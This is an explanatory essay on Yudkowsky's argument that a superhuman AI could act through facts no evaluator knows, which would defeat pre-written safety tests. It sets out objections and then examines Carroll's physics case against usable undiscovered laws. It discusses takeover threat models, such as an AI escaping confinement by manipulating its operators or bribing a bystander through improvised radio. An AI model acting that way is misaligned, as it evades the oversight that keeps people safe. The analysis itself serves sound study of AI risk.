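# Could a superhuman AI act through scientific facts that its human evaluators do not know?

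## What is the argument that an AI could act through facts no human knows?

Evaluators at companies and government institutes test AI systems to decide whether they are safe to use. They usually think of harmful things a system might do, then check whether it does them. One argument for expecting catastrophe from advanced AI starts from a limit of this method. A superhuman system, meaning an AI that outperforms the best human experts at research and planning, might act through a regularity that no human has discovered. A regularity is any dependable pattern in how the world behaves, from a basic law of physics to a quirk of one kind of memory chip. Evaluators cannot write a test for an action that relies on a regularity they do not know.

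The argument comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His usual illustration is the air conditioner. Suppose somebody in the tenth century had to guess how people a thousand years later would cool their houses. That person would understand the problem and could suggest sensible answers, such as building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but would not think of air conditioning. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the hot gas release heat outdoors until it condenses. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a region of low pressure, where it evaporates, turns cold and absorbs heat from the room. Even with an exact drawing of the machine, a medieval observer would have no reason to expect cold air, because the drawing does not show how pressure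 relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

*Cognitive uncontainability* is an entry in Arbital, an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. In its example, the observer sees a sketch of an air conditioner but doesn't see it run. This condition matters because anyone standing in front of a working air conditioner would feel the cold, whatever they knew about gases.

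Yudkowsky calls the modern engineer's position relative to the medieval observer "strong cognitive uncontainability." An agent is strongly uncontainable for a group of observers if it can think of strategies that depend on parts of the world those observers cannot model, and has the options to carry them out. Even if the observers were told exactly what the agent was going to do, they would not expect it to work until they learned further facts.

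Under this definition, uncontainability depends on the observer and the domain as well as the agent, so the same agent can be uncontainable in medicine but containable in a board game. The definition also leaves open whether the observers could ever learn F. A medieval blacksmith could learn how an air conditioner works if someone explained it, but a chimpanzee could not. Yudkowsky lists as an open question whether a superintelligence would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a chimpanzee's. The argument about testing requires only that the evaluators don't know F, even if they could learn it.

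### Missing facts and longer searches

An agent can surprise people without knowing anything they don't. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Arbital notes that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Stockfish, a leading chess program, in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and adds that he can still predict who will win. The rules of chess are fully known, so a grandmaster puzzled by one of Stockfish's moves would need more time and a deeper search to see why it is good, but no new discovery about the world.

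Unpredictability also doesn't require great intelligence. A program that searches an unusual part of a design space may baffle people while being less competent than they are overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

Tic-tac-toe lies at the other extreme. The game is so small that a person who knows the basic strategy will draw against any opponent, however clever. The same entry adds that a physical computer playing the game may have options outside its rules. Its half-joking example is a computer that makes its transistors act as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face.

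Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, when its space of possible strategies is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and people do not know enough about how it works to easily rule out particular events or goals. He lists examples in rough order of richness: tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as pure games, then tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the internet, and the real world as a whole. He thinks almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all anyone knows, because physical things affect one another in so many ways. He quantifies the claim by saying that people should give at least a one-third probability to being unable to contain any superintelligence that can do more than report what is provable in standard set theory. He does not derive this figure, and it is best read as a statement of his confidence.

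Yudkowsky recognises that a causal connection does not by itself give an agent control. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon, but nobody thinks an AI could isolate and use such a small effect. An unknown influence matters to the argument only if an agent can use it to control outcomes.

The line between a missing fact and a longer search is also less sharp than the chess example suggests. MIRI's *The Problem*, a long statement of the case for AI as an extinction threat, recounts that AlphaGo Zero went in three days from knowing nothing about Go to playing far better than any human, without studying a single human game. Everything it learned followed from rules that players had known for centuries. People could in principle have worked it all out, but they had not, and an expert shown one of its moves might have had no idea why it was good. Whether that counts as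 a missing fact depends on whether people "know" everything that follows from what they know, but the distinction hardly matters to an evaluator with limited time to work out those consequences.

### The argument in steps

With these ideas in place, the argument runs:

1. There are usable regularities that no human knows.
2. A superhuman system could find some of them.
3. Having found one, it could act on it with the means it has.
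4. Evaluators write tests from what they know.
5. So no test they write includes that action.

The conclusion concerns tests that specify an action in advance. Evaluators can also watch for an outcome without knowing how a system might bring it about, and whether that would make testing adequate is a separate question. The argument also concerns only what a system could do. Yudkowsky and MIRI have other reasons for thinking that it would want to do harm, and a reader can accept the five steps while rejecting all of those reasons.

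Yudkowsky's own versions are looser and in places stronger. His essay *AGI Ruin*, first published in 2022 and now hosted by MIRI in a revised form, is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. In item 28, he argues that people cannot foresee all of a powerful AI's options because it searches parts of the space of options that they do not. On its own, this is the same as the chess point. In item 29, he adds that an AI's outputs pass through a "huge, not-fully-known-to-us domain" before they have their real effects, so people cannot tell whether those effects will be good by inspecting an output.

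Item 30, the most ambitious of them, concerns what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. If people could already carry one out, they would not need the AI's help. So any plan the AI supplies must draw on something people did not know, at least that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. Yudkowsky concludes that humans could not check any such plan and then safely use it.

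The fact that people could not have found a plan does not show that they cannot check it. A mathematician who receives a proof may not have known that this sequence of lines led to the theorem, but can still check it line by line. The inference holds only if the plan depends on facts that do not appear in it, as the air conditioner's drawing depends on the behaviour of gases. Item 29 gives a reason to think this will often be true of plans that act on the physical world, but there is no such reason for proofs.

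In item 36, Yudkowsky applies the air conditioner example to people. He argues that human brains are poorly understood and behave oddly (optical illusions are one of his examples), so a person facing a superintelligence should expect to lose to "magic", his word for a strategy that would make no sense even to someone who saw it beforehand. He infers that confining an AI and letting it talk only to human operators could work only with relatively weak systems.

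Yudkowsky returned to the theme with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider it a "hard call" to predict which strategy a superintelligence would use or which strange technologies it would invent, but an "easy call" that people would lose to it, just as anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human without predicting its moves. The online notes to the sixth chapter, *We’d Lose*, say that the printed chapter addresses, among other questions, the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technology.

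The comparison with Stockfish is weaker than it seems. People are sure that Stockfish will win because they have seen chess programs win many games, but no comparable record exists for contests between humanity and a superhuman system. Chess also has no undiscovered rules. Yudkowsky gave a better parallel for unknown facts in a 2025 podcast interview, which readers excerpted in the forum thread *Foyle's Shortform*. He imagines Aztecs on the shore, watching a ship larger than any they could build. One of them estimates how many warriors it could hold and feels safe. Another wonders whether people with better ships might also have better weapons, perhaps sticks that make a noise and leave the person they point at lying on the ground. The reply is that nobody knows how to make such a stick. In a variant, soldiers of 1825 who have never heard of tanks or nuclear weapons prepare to face whatever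 comes through a portal from 2025.

MIRI draws the same comparison between an eleventh-century army and a twenty-first-century one, and applies it to planning. It says people could anticipate a hundred new kinds of attack and "still not have scratched the surface". These examples show that a side can lose to a weapon whose principle it does not know, but not how many such principles remain for a machine to find.

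### Three kinds of unknown

The first premise covers very different kinds of ignorance. An unknown law is a basic rule of physics that nobody has discovered, such as one describing a fifth force alongside gravity, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. An unknown consequence follows from known laws or axioms, but nobody has worked it out or observed it. The best play in Go was an example until programs found it. An unknown particular is an unnoticed fact about one kind of device, organism or brain, such as a flaw in one make of memory chip that lets a program alter data it has no permission to change.

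Someone could know the fundamental laws of physics and still not know how an air conditioner works. An expanding vapour cools because of the motion of its molecules and the forces between them, so an observer who knew the laws governing both but had never thought about compressors would be missing only a consequence of those laws. The example tends to make readers think of unknown laws because the medieval observer knew nothing of modern physics. But even a complete list of the fundamental laws would not rule out an AI acting through consequences that humans have not worked out.

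The argument works if even one of these kinds of fact is plentiful. Showing that physics holds no more usable forces would leave the versions about consequences and particulars unanswered. A machine would also find each kind differently. Deduction may be enough to find a consequence. Finding a new force would probably require measurements that nobody has made, and finding a flaw in a chip would probably require access to the chip or a very good description of it. Evidence that machines are good at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that they are good at the others.

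### General reasons for and against

Yudkowsky gives two general kinds of argument for expecting strong uncontainability. The first is that people know little about some domains. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and many of its workings are unknown. Past ways of exploiting it often came as a surprise, so more surprises are likely. The second is historical. People in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, even though both belonged to the same species, and Yudkowsky asks why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe.

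The historical argument is a good reason not to be complacent, but it treats the present as one more century in a series and so ignores what people now know that their ancestors did not. MIRI itself has warned against relying on this kind of reasoning. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers a critic who dismissed fears of AI partly because they resemble earlier human follies. The response points out that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, yet anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. It argues that getting such bets right requires people to "wade into the messy inside-view arguments", meaning the details of the particular case. The same advice applies to a bet that present-day physics will be overturned, as medieval physics was.

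Yudkowsky contrasts these domains with ones that people seem to know well, such as chemistry. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry with great precision and understand where those rules come from, so he thinks it safe to say that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but leave the nuclei alone, and the number of protons in the nucleus (82 for lead, 79 for gold) determines which element an atom is. This argument rules out the result by any such method, however clever the agent, without anyone having to list the methods first. People have few such limits for the outcomes evaluators worry about most, since nothing in chemistry rules out a new poison.

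His remaining counterargument comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that people see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy large and old enough to have produced many. If unknown physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had yet visited, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain, so that absence is some evidence against such physics. Yudkowsky calls this evidence weak, and it bears only on powers whose use would be visible across interstellar distances. Astronomers could not see any trace of a flaw in a processor or an odd response of the immune system.

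### Does the argument prove too much?

An appeal to unknown facts seems able to support any fear. Someone might worry that a new vacuum cleaner will burn down the house by a mechanism no engineer has thought of, and no inspection could rule this out, because inspections rely on known mechanisms. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the whole case for AI catastrophe has this flaw. Whenever one route to disaster is ruled out, it says, another takes its place, so no amount of evidence is ever enough to refute the case.

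Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, offer the closest thing to a developed version of this objection. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, they dispute the claim that well-behaved AI systems may be hiding alien motives. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Many motives would fit the act, they argue, but the poison theory is implausible without specific evidence of murderous intent. They ask for predictions that follow from a theory supported by evidence, including evidence from earlier and weaker systems, and do not require Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an actual hostile superintelligence. The same objection readily applies to the claim that an AI could act through facts no human knows.

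The numbered premises partly answer this objection. Unknown regularities exist for the vacuum cleaner too, and its inspectors also rely on what they know. But a vacuum cleaner does not look for regularities and cannot plan around one, so the second premise does not hold for it. The cookie-baking colleague can plan, but cannot do better research than the best experts. The argument applies only to a system that is much better than people at discovery and has some means of acting, and few things fit that description.

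Unknown facts might also protect people, by wrecking a hostile plan in ways its maker did not foresee. MIRI compares a related argument, that ignorance of the details makes good outcomes as likely as bad ones, to believing that a lottery ticket has a 50 per cent chance of winning because it either wins or loses. A more direct answer is that a system that has discovered some facts unknown to humans will build its plans on the ones that help. Facts it has not discovered can still make those plans fail, and a plan that relies more on untried effects is likely to run into more of them.

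The argument establishes only that an AI might act through a fact no evaluator knows, not how likely this is. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a review of the 2025 book, expresses deep mistrust of "Pascalian muggings", arguments in which the size of a threatened loss makes up for the lack of any reason to think it likely. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, similarly objects that the book offers thought experiments for an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. Both objections are fair if the five steps are taken alone.

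A reply to the LessWrong post argues that enough evidence could change the probability of a claim even if nobody could strictly refute it, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence about each premise. The first three premises must all hold, so their joint probability is found by multiplying the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Someone who gave each premise 0.9 would get about 0.73 for all three, while someone who gave each 0.5 would get 0.125. These illustrative figures show that moderate differences of judgement about questions open to study can change the result substantially. Repeated failure to find any new force that ordinary equipment could use would count against one version of the first premise. Discovering that a machine was using a physical effect its designers had never noticed would support the second and third.

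## Could there be undiscovered laws of physics that ordinary machines could use?

Undiscovered laws of physics almost certainly exist. The Standard Model, physicists' best theory of particles, covers every known particle and every force except gravity. But according to *The 2027-2034 Vision for Nuclear Physics in Canada* (2026), it cannot explain dark matter, dark energy or why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. The argument holds only if an AI system could use an undiscovered law with equipment it might control, such as a computer, a chemistry laboratory or a factory.

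Sean Carroll, an American physicist and philosopher, argued in 2021 that there are no undiscovered laws of physics that ordinary machines could use. He claims that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life at the level of particles and forces. Those laws make up the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and applies wherever gravity is weak. This includes everything on Earth but excludes black holes, the very early universe and perhaps neutron stars.

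To make this case, Carroll has to show that the known particles behave as the Core Theory predicts in everyday conditions, whatever deeper theory underlies it. He also has to show that no other particle or force acts on ordinary matter strongly enough to make a difference.

### Effective field theories

A quantum field theory treats particles as vibrations of fields that fill all of space. To predict what happens when two particles meet, physicists add up contributions from every process that could occur as they interact. As McKenzie (2024) explains in *No grounds for effective theories*, this looked hopeless at first because the theory places each interaction at a single point, and quantum uncertainty means that a wider range of energies contributes in a smaller region. Even a prediction about slow, cold particles seemed to require knowing the physics at unlimited energies, and the sums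 came out infinite.

The American physicist Kenneth Wilson found the modern way of understanding this problem. Physicists pick an energy, called the cutoff and written Λ, and average over everything that happens above it. What remains is an effective field theory, which is accurate below the cutoff whatever happens above. The averaging changes the values of constants such as masses and charges, which people have to measure anyway. It also adds an endless series of extra terms, each multiplied by a factor (E/Λ)ⁿ, where E is the energy of the process and n grows from term to term. For a process at 10 electron volts and a cutoff of 10¹¹, E/Λ is 10⁻¹⁰ and its square is 10⁻²⁰. (An electron volt, or eV, is the energy an electron gains when it crosses one volt.)

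Radioactivity provides an example. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron, as an interaction at a single point, with one constant, G_F, for its strength. Physicists later discovered that a heavy particle, the W boson, carries the interaction. At energies far below the W's mass, the full theory reduces to Fermi's, with G_F = √2g²/8M_W², where g is the strength of the W's coupling and M_W is its mass (Gorringe 2026, *Precision Muon Physics*). Fermi could make good predictions without knowing about the W because the constant already included its low-energy effects.

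So heavy particles do affect everyday matter, and without the W boson the Sun could not fuse hydrogen. But at ordinary energies they act through constants that people can measure at those energies, so discovering the particle behind a constant doesn't let a machine that works at a few electron volts do anything new. A possible exception is a very small extra term that might permit a process the known terms forbid, as Fermi's did. Experimenters would see that process as a rare event, and rare events are hard to use.

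Carroll also assumes that the numbers multiplying the extra terms are neither enormous nor minute. The assumption holds in models where theorists know the full high-energy theory and can calculate these numbers, and experiments limit the possible exceptions. But nobody has derived it from the principles of field theory alone.

### How far everyday energies lie below the cutoff

The energy that matters is the energy per particle, because a heavy object can carry a great deal of energy in total while each of its particles has very little. Carroll's figures are:

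| Process or limit | Energy per particle (eV) |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Removal of the electron from a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Fusion of deuterium with tritium | about 2 × 10⁷ |
| Generous upper limit for everyday life | 10⁹ |
| Particle collisions that physicists have explored thoroughly | 10¹¹ |

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN, collides protons at a total energy of 10¹³ eV. Each proton's energy is divided among its many constituents, so Carroll uses 10¹¹ eV for the cutoff. That is a hundred times his generous limit for everyday life and more than a billion times the energies of chemistry.

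Ordinary machines work near the top of the table. A processor runs at about one volt, so its electrons gain about one electron volt each. Cosmic rays strike chips with far more energy, but no program can control when one will arrive.

The same gap in energy explains why, in Yudkowsky's example, no intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Removing protons from a lead nucleus takes millions of electron volts per proton, and chemical reactions supply only a few electron volts. A reactor or an accelerator can change one element into another, so the limit rules out the chemical method but not the goal. Proposals to use known physics to prove that AI systems are safe would depend on limits of this kind.

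### Why an influential particle would show up in a collider

Suppose an unknown particle, X, passes through ordinary matter and affects it. Carroll uses crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory, to show that physicists could then make X in a collider.

1. To affect matter, X has to interact with something in it, such as an electron. The two do this by exchanging another particle, Y, which may also be unknown.
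2. Physicists draw the event as a diagram in which an electron and X come in, pass Y between them and go out again. A formula attached to the diagram gives the probability.
3. Crossing symmetry allows them to turn the diagram through ninety degrees. Any particle that now runs backwards in time counts as its antiparticle, and the formula for the turned diagram is related to the original one.
4. In the turned diagram, an electron meets a positron, its antiparticle. They annihilate into Y, and Y becomes an X and an anti-X.
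5. So if X interacts noticeably with electrons, collisions between electrons and positrons must produce it at a predictable rate, as long as they have enough energy.

If X interacted with quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons, but not with electrons, collisions would still produce it through short-lived quarks. X could not have electric charge or interact through the strong nuclear force, because physicists would have noticed such a particle long ago. It would therefore cross a detector without leaving a track, so physicists have to look for it indirectly.

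They did so with the Z boson, a heavy particle that carries the weak nuclear force. The more kinds of particle a Z can decay into, the sooner it decays and the wider the range of energies at which it appears. The Large Electron-Positron Collider, which ran at CERN from 1989 to 2000, measured the width of this range. Physicists express the result as a number of neutrino types, of which three are known. Carroll cites a value of 2.9840 ± 0.0082, about two standard deviations below three.

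Janot and Jadach later removed the discrepancy in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP* (2019). The experimenters had calculated the number of collisions from the rate at which electrons and positrons glanced off each other, but the predicted rate was about 0.048 per cent too high. Correcting for this and for a disturbance caused by the beams changes the count to 2.9963 ± 0.0074. The new figure slightly strengthens Carroll's argument because it is consistent with three types and rules out a fourth.

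According to Carroll, this means that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV interacts with known matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that only about one of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a human body in a lifetime hits an atom.

Particles too heavy for colliders to make could still be present around us, but they would have to be scarce. If their total mass exceeded that of dark matter, astronomers would see the gravitational effects. For particles of 10¹¹ eV, this limit allows about three per litre of space near the Earth, while a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules.

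### How strong could a fifth force be?

A light particle might interact too feebly for colliders to detect and still build up a force field between large objects, as gravity does. Physicists look for such a force by checking whether the attraction between two masses departs from Newton's law. They usually write the energy of the attraction as

V(r) = −(Gm₁m₂/r) × [1 + α exp(−r/λ)]

where r is the distance between the masses m₁ and m₂ and G is Newton's constant. The number α gives the strength of the new force relative to gravity, and λ gives its range, beyond which it fades quickly. The lighter the particle that carries the force, the longer the range.

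The main instrument is the torsion balance, which hangs test masses from a thin fibre and records how far a nearby mass twists it. *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law* (2020) reports University of Washington measurements at separations from 3 millimetres down to 52 micrometres, about the width of a hair. Newton's law fitted the data very well. The results imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that any new force as strong as gravity has a range below 38.6 micrometres.

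That is tighter than Carroll's rough limits, which already ruled out any new force as strong as gravity with a range above 100 micrometres. For ranges of a millimetre or more, he put the limit below a thousandth of gravity's strength. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) reports a best limit below one ten-thousandth at centimetre scales. Gravity between everyday objects is already tiny. Two people of 70 kilograms standing a metre apart attract each other with a force equal to the weight of about 30 micrograms, so a machine could exert almost no push using a still weaker force.

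The limits are weaker at shorter distances, where stray electrical forces swamp the measurement. At one micrometre, a force a billion times stronger than gravity could exist, but it would have only 10⁻²⁷ times the strength of electromagnetism. At atomic distances, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, Carroll puts the limit at a millionth of electromagnetism. A millionth of the energy in a carbon bond is, roughly, several thousand times smaller than the energy of random thermal motion at room temperature. A force of that size could shift a precise measurement in a physics laboratory, but it would not make a new kind of chemistry possible.

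Murata and colleagues found that the best limits on undiscovered forces come from colliders at distances below 10 picometres and from the scattering of slow neutrons between 10 picometres and 10 nanometres. Measurements of the Casimir force, a quantum attraction between nearby surfaces, set the best limits from 10 nanometres to one micrometre, and torsion balances set them from one micrometre to a metre. Murata and colleagues plot only the limits on attractive forces, but they say that the limits on repulsive ones look similar.

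### Do any recent anomalies threaten the argument?

Several measurements seemed to disagree with the Standard Model when Carroll wrote, and any of them could have been the first sign of a new law.

The best-known example concerns the muon, a short-lived relative of the electron that has about 200 times its mass and behaves like a small magnet. Particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon make its magnetism about 0.1 per cent stronger than the simplest theory predicts, and undiscovered particles would add to this excess. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York found a larger excess than expected, and the gap between measurement and prediction later grew to more than three standard deviations.

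That gap has now closed, mainly because the prediction changed. The hardest part of the prediction to calculate is the contribution of quarks. Theorists used to estimate it from measured collisions of electrons with positrons, but they can now calculate it from the theory of the strong force by dividing space and time into a grid. In 2025 an international group of theorists adopted the grid calculations, which give a quark contribution about 3 per cent larger. Gorringe puts the predicted excess at 0.00116592033 and the measured one at 0.001165920715, a difference well within the uncertainties. The experimenters at Fermilab agree in their *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026). Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, credit their grid calculation with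 "completely eliminating the tension".

The collision experiments still conflict with one another, and most of them conflict with the grid calculations. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, found a gap of 4.6 standard deviations between the two methods in a smaller part of the same prediction when they left out the newest collision data. The prediction is also several times less precise than the measurement, so an effect of new physics could still go undetected. Any such effect would be very small, since the old and new predictions differ by about two parts in a billion of the muon's total magnetism. A muon at rest also lasts only two millionths of a second.

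A stranger anomaly comes from ATOMKI, a nuclear physics institute in Hungary. Excited beryllium nuclei sometimes emit an electron and a positron as they lose energy, and researchers there saw more of these pairs than expected flying apart at certain angles. An unknown particle with a mass of 17 million eV, which they named X17, would explain the excess. They also saw an excess from helium nuclei at a different angle, where the same particle would produce one.

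Attempts to confirm X17 have given mixed results. According to *Where to find X(17)?* (2026), one team reproduced the beryllium result at more than four standard deviations, while the MEG II experiment repeated the measurement and found no significant signal. PADME, an Italian experiment that fires positrons at a fixed target, found a small excess near the expected energy. *Potential for the discovery of the protophobic boson at the STCF* (2025) puts this excess at 1.8 standard deviations after allowing for the number of energies searched, and attributes MEG II's null result to limited sensitivity. The question was still open in November 2026, when *Feebly-Interacting Particle Searches* (2026) noted that PADME had more data to analyse.

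Of these anomalies, X17 bears most directly on Carroll's argument, because its energy lies well inside his everyday regime. If it exists, the list of known particles at those energies is incomplete. The part of his claim that matters here would still hold, because he allows for new particles as long as they barely affect ordinary matter. A force carried by X17 would have a range of about 10⁻¹⁴ metres, ten thousand times smaller than an atom. It could slightly change what happens inside nuclei, but it would not act between neighbouring atoms.

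The lifetime of the neutron is also in dispute. Experimenters who trap neutrons and count the survivors get 878.3 seconds, while those who count the protons produced by neutrons decaying in a beam get 888.45 seconds. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) puts the discrepancy at six standard deviations. One of the methods could have an unnoticed error, or about 1 per cent of neutrons could decay in an unknown way that produces no proton. The Standard Model's prediction agrees with the trap result. Even if the unknown decay exists, it would concern free neutrons, which are scarce outside reactors and accelerators.

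Physicists also use atoms to look for new forces. Isotopes of an element differ only in their number of neutrons, which slightly shifts the frequencies of light they absorb. If physicists plot the shifts in one frequency against those in another, known effects give a nearly straight line, and a new force between electrons and neutrons would bend it. *Precision Isotope-Shift Measurement of the 1S0 ↔ 3P2 Transition* (2026) reports a large bend and shows that a new particle could not account for all of it, though it might contribute. *Comprehensive Inclusion of Higher-order Ca+ Isotope Shifts in the King's Plot* (2025) reports that, in calcium, a fuller treatment of the known effects tightened the limit on such a force about tenfold.

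### What Carroll does not claim

Carroll's argument leaves open how much an AI could find among the unknown consequences of known laws. He does not claim that he has a proof, that physics is nearly finished, or that knowing the laws of particles tells anyone much about psychology or economics.

He says the last discovery in fundamental physics that anyone put to practical use was arguably the pion, a short-lived particle that helps bind nuclei together, in 1947. Later inventions, including quantum computers, rearrange particles and forces that physicists already knew. The particles still to be discovered either need accelerators costing billions of dollars and then decay almost at once, or hardly interact with anything. People can disagree about which discoveries count as fundamental and what counts as a practical use. What humans have managed to use is also weaker evidence about a superhuman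 system than the measured limits are.

Carroll concedes that his argument could fail if the world does not follow the rules of field theory, and he gives three examples:

- A force might depend on how particles are arranged. The same electrons, protons and neutrons might produce it when they form a brain but not when they form a melon.
- In standard quantum mechanics the outcome of a measurement is random, apart from fixed probabilities. Perhaps there is a hidden pattern that steers systems towards particular results.
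- Something that isn't physical might act on matter.

The force that depends on how matter is arranged matters most for the argument about AI. Physicists test forces mostly on simple lumps of matter, while processors and brains are extremely intricate. Carroll knows of no careful study of this possibility. Engineers design chips using known physics and the chips work, which is some indirect evidence against such a force. A large unknown effect would cause errors that nobody could explain, though a small one might be mistaken for noise.

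Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions most physicists' belief that what happens at large scales follows completely from what happens at small ones. Adlam argues that the equations linking the scales can usually run in either direction, so large-scale facts might constrain small-scale ones. If so, tests on a few particles at a time might miss something about large systems. Adlam suggests that physicists explore this possibility but does not offer evidence of a new force.

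Readers of Carroll's blog post *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* raised two further objections. One was that physicists who had never discovered quantum mechanics could study photosynthesis and attribute everything they failed to explain to its complexity, and that people today might be making the same mistake with living cells. The objection has some merit, but a new principle would have to make a difference in a warm, wet cell and leave no trace in a century of precise experiments on simpler matter.

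The other reader pointed out that "everyday life" changes, since future devices might connect exotic phenomena to familiar ones. This limits what the argument shows about AI. Carroll's evidence concerns matter under ordinary conditions, so it is evidence against an AI being able to use new physics through a processor, a power supply or a set of chemicals. It is much weaker evidence against an AI being able to do so through accelerators or detectors that it builds.

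### Was every earlier generation just as confident?

In his argument from history, Yudkowsky asks why the present generation should be the first to have the true laws of nature. Carroll agrees that the present laws are probably not the final ones, but he argues in Discover that a theory can be right within one range of conditions and useless outside it, so people are mistaken to sort theories into right and wrong. Engineers can still use Newton's law of gravity to fly a rocket to the Moon, although Einstein replaced it more than a century ago.

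He also argues that physicists could not tell from Newton's law where it would fail. It failed where gravity was strong, but before anyone checked, it could just as easily have failed where gravity was weak or where objects moved fast. With an effective field theory, physicists can calculate in advance how the errors grow as the energy approaches the cutoff, so they have grounds to trust it in untested situations as long as the energies stay low.

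This reply is strong but incomplete, because the calculation depends on general principles. Carroll cites the physicist Steven Weinberg, who held that any theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and relativity, contains particles, and does not let distant experiments affect one another. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem", meaning that physicists believe it without a rigorous proof. Past failures might therefore still be a reason to doubt these principles, even if they are no longer a reason to doubt the list of particles. However, physicists have tested these principles to very high precision, unlike the principles of medieval physics.

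Radioactivity is the hardest historical case for Carroll's argument to explain. Henri Becquerel discovered it in 1896 with uranium salts and photographic plates, which any good laboratory of the time could obtain. Ordinary rock had been emitting radiation under laws that were entirely unknown, and within fifty years people had used those laws to build a bomb. A physicist in 1890 who was confident that ordinary machines could not use any undiscovered laws would have been wrong. But physicists then had never probed the energies inside a nucleus and could not explain why the Sun shines or what determines the properties of the elements. Physicists have since explored collisions at energies thousands of times higher than those of radioactivity, and the basic facts they still cannot explain, such as dark matter, come mostly from astronomy.

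Carroll's argument does not rule out usable new physics at energies beyond those that colliders have reached, and a system that controlled large industries might eventually build machines that reach them. The Fermi paradox is only weak evidence against spectacular new physics such as faster-than-light travel, because intelligent life may be so rare that no older civilisation existed to discover it.

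## If the basic laws are known, what is left to discover?

In 1929 the English physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind a large part of physics and all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the exact equations were much too complicated to solve. Physicists built the first transistor in 1947 and the first laser in 1960, and neither device needed a law that Dirac's generation did not know. So even if Carroll is right that physicists know every law that matters in everyday life, people may know only a small part of what those laws imply.

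### Why nobody can calculate everything from the laws

An electron has a property called spin, which is always either up or down when measured. Two electrons therefore have four possible arrangements: up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. A quantum system can be in a combination of all its arrangements, so an exact description needs a separate number for each one. The squared size of that number gives the probability of finding the arrangement. Three electrons need eight numbers, and N electrons need 2^N.

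For 50 particles, that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, which would fill roughly 18 million gigabytes of memory. For 300 particles, it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A grain of table salt has about 10¹⁸ atoms.

Larger computers hardly help, because each extra particle doubles the size of the description. A machine with a million times more memory could handle only 20 more particles. A quantum computer would avoid part of the problem, since it could hold the state of N two-state particles in about N quantum bits and simulate how they change over time. But it might still take too long to find a material's lowest-energy state, which determines most of the material's properties at low temperatures. Computer scientists do not expect a fast method that works for every material, though nobody has proved that none exists.

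### Why physicists can still predict so much

Describing an arbitrary state takes 2^N numbers, but the states that occur in nature are far from arbitrary. Particles mostly affect their neighbours, so physicists can often describe a cold material accurately with far fewer numbers.

Chemists usually use density functional theory. A full description of ten electrons depends on thirty coordinates, three for each electron. With only ten grid points per coordinate, that takes 10³⁰ numbers. The electron density, meaning how concentrated the electrons are at each point in space, depends on three coordinates, so it takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density of the lowest-energy state determines everything else about the system. But nobody knows the exact formula for calculating the energy from the density, so chemists use approximations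 that work well for some substances and badly for others.

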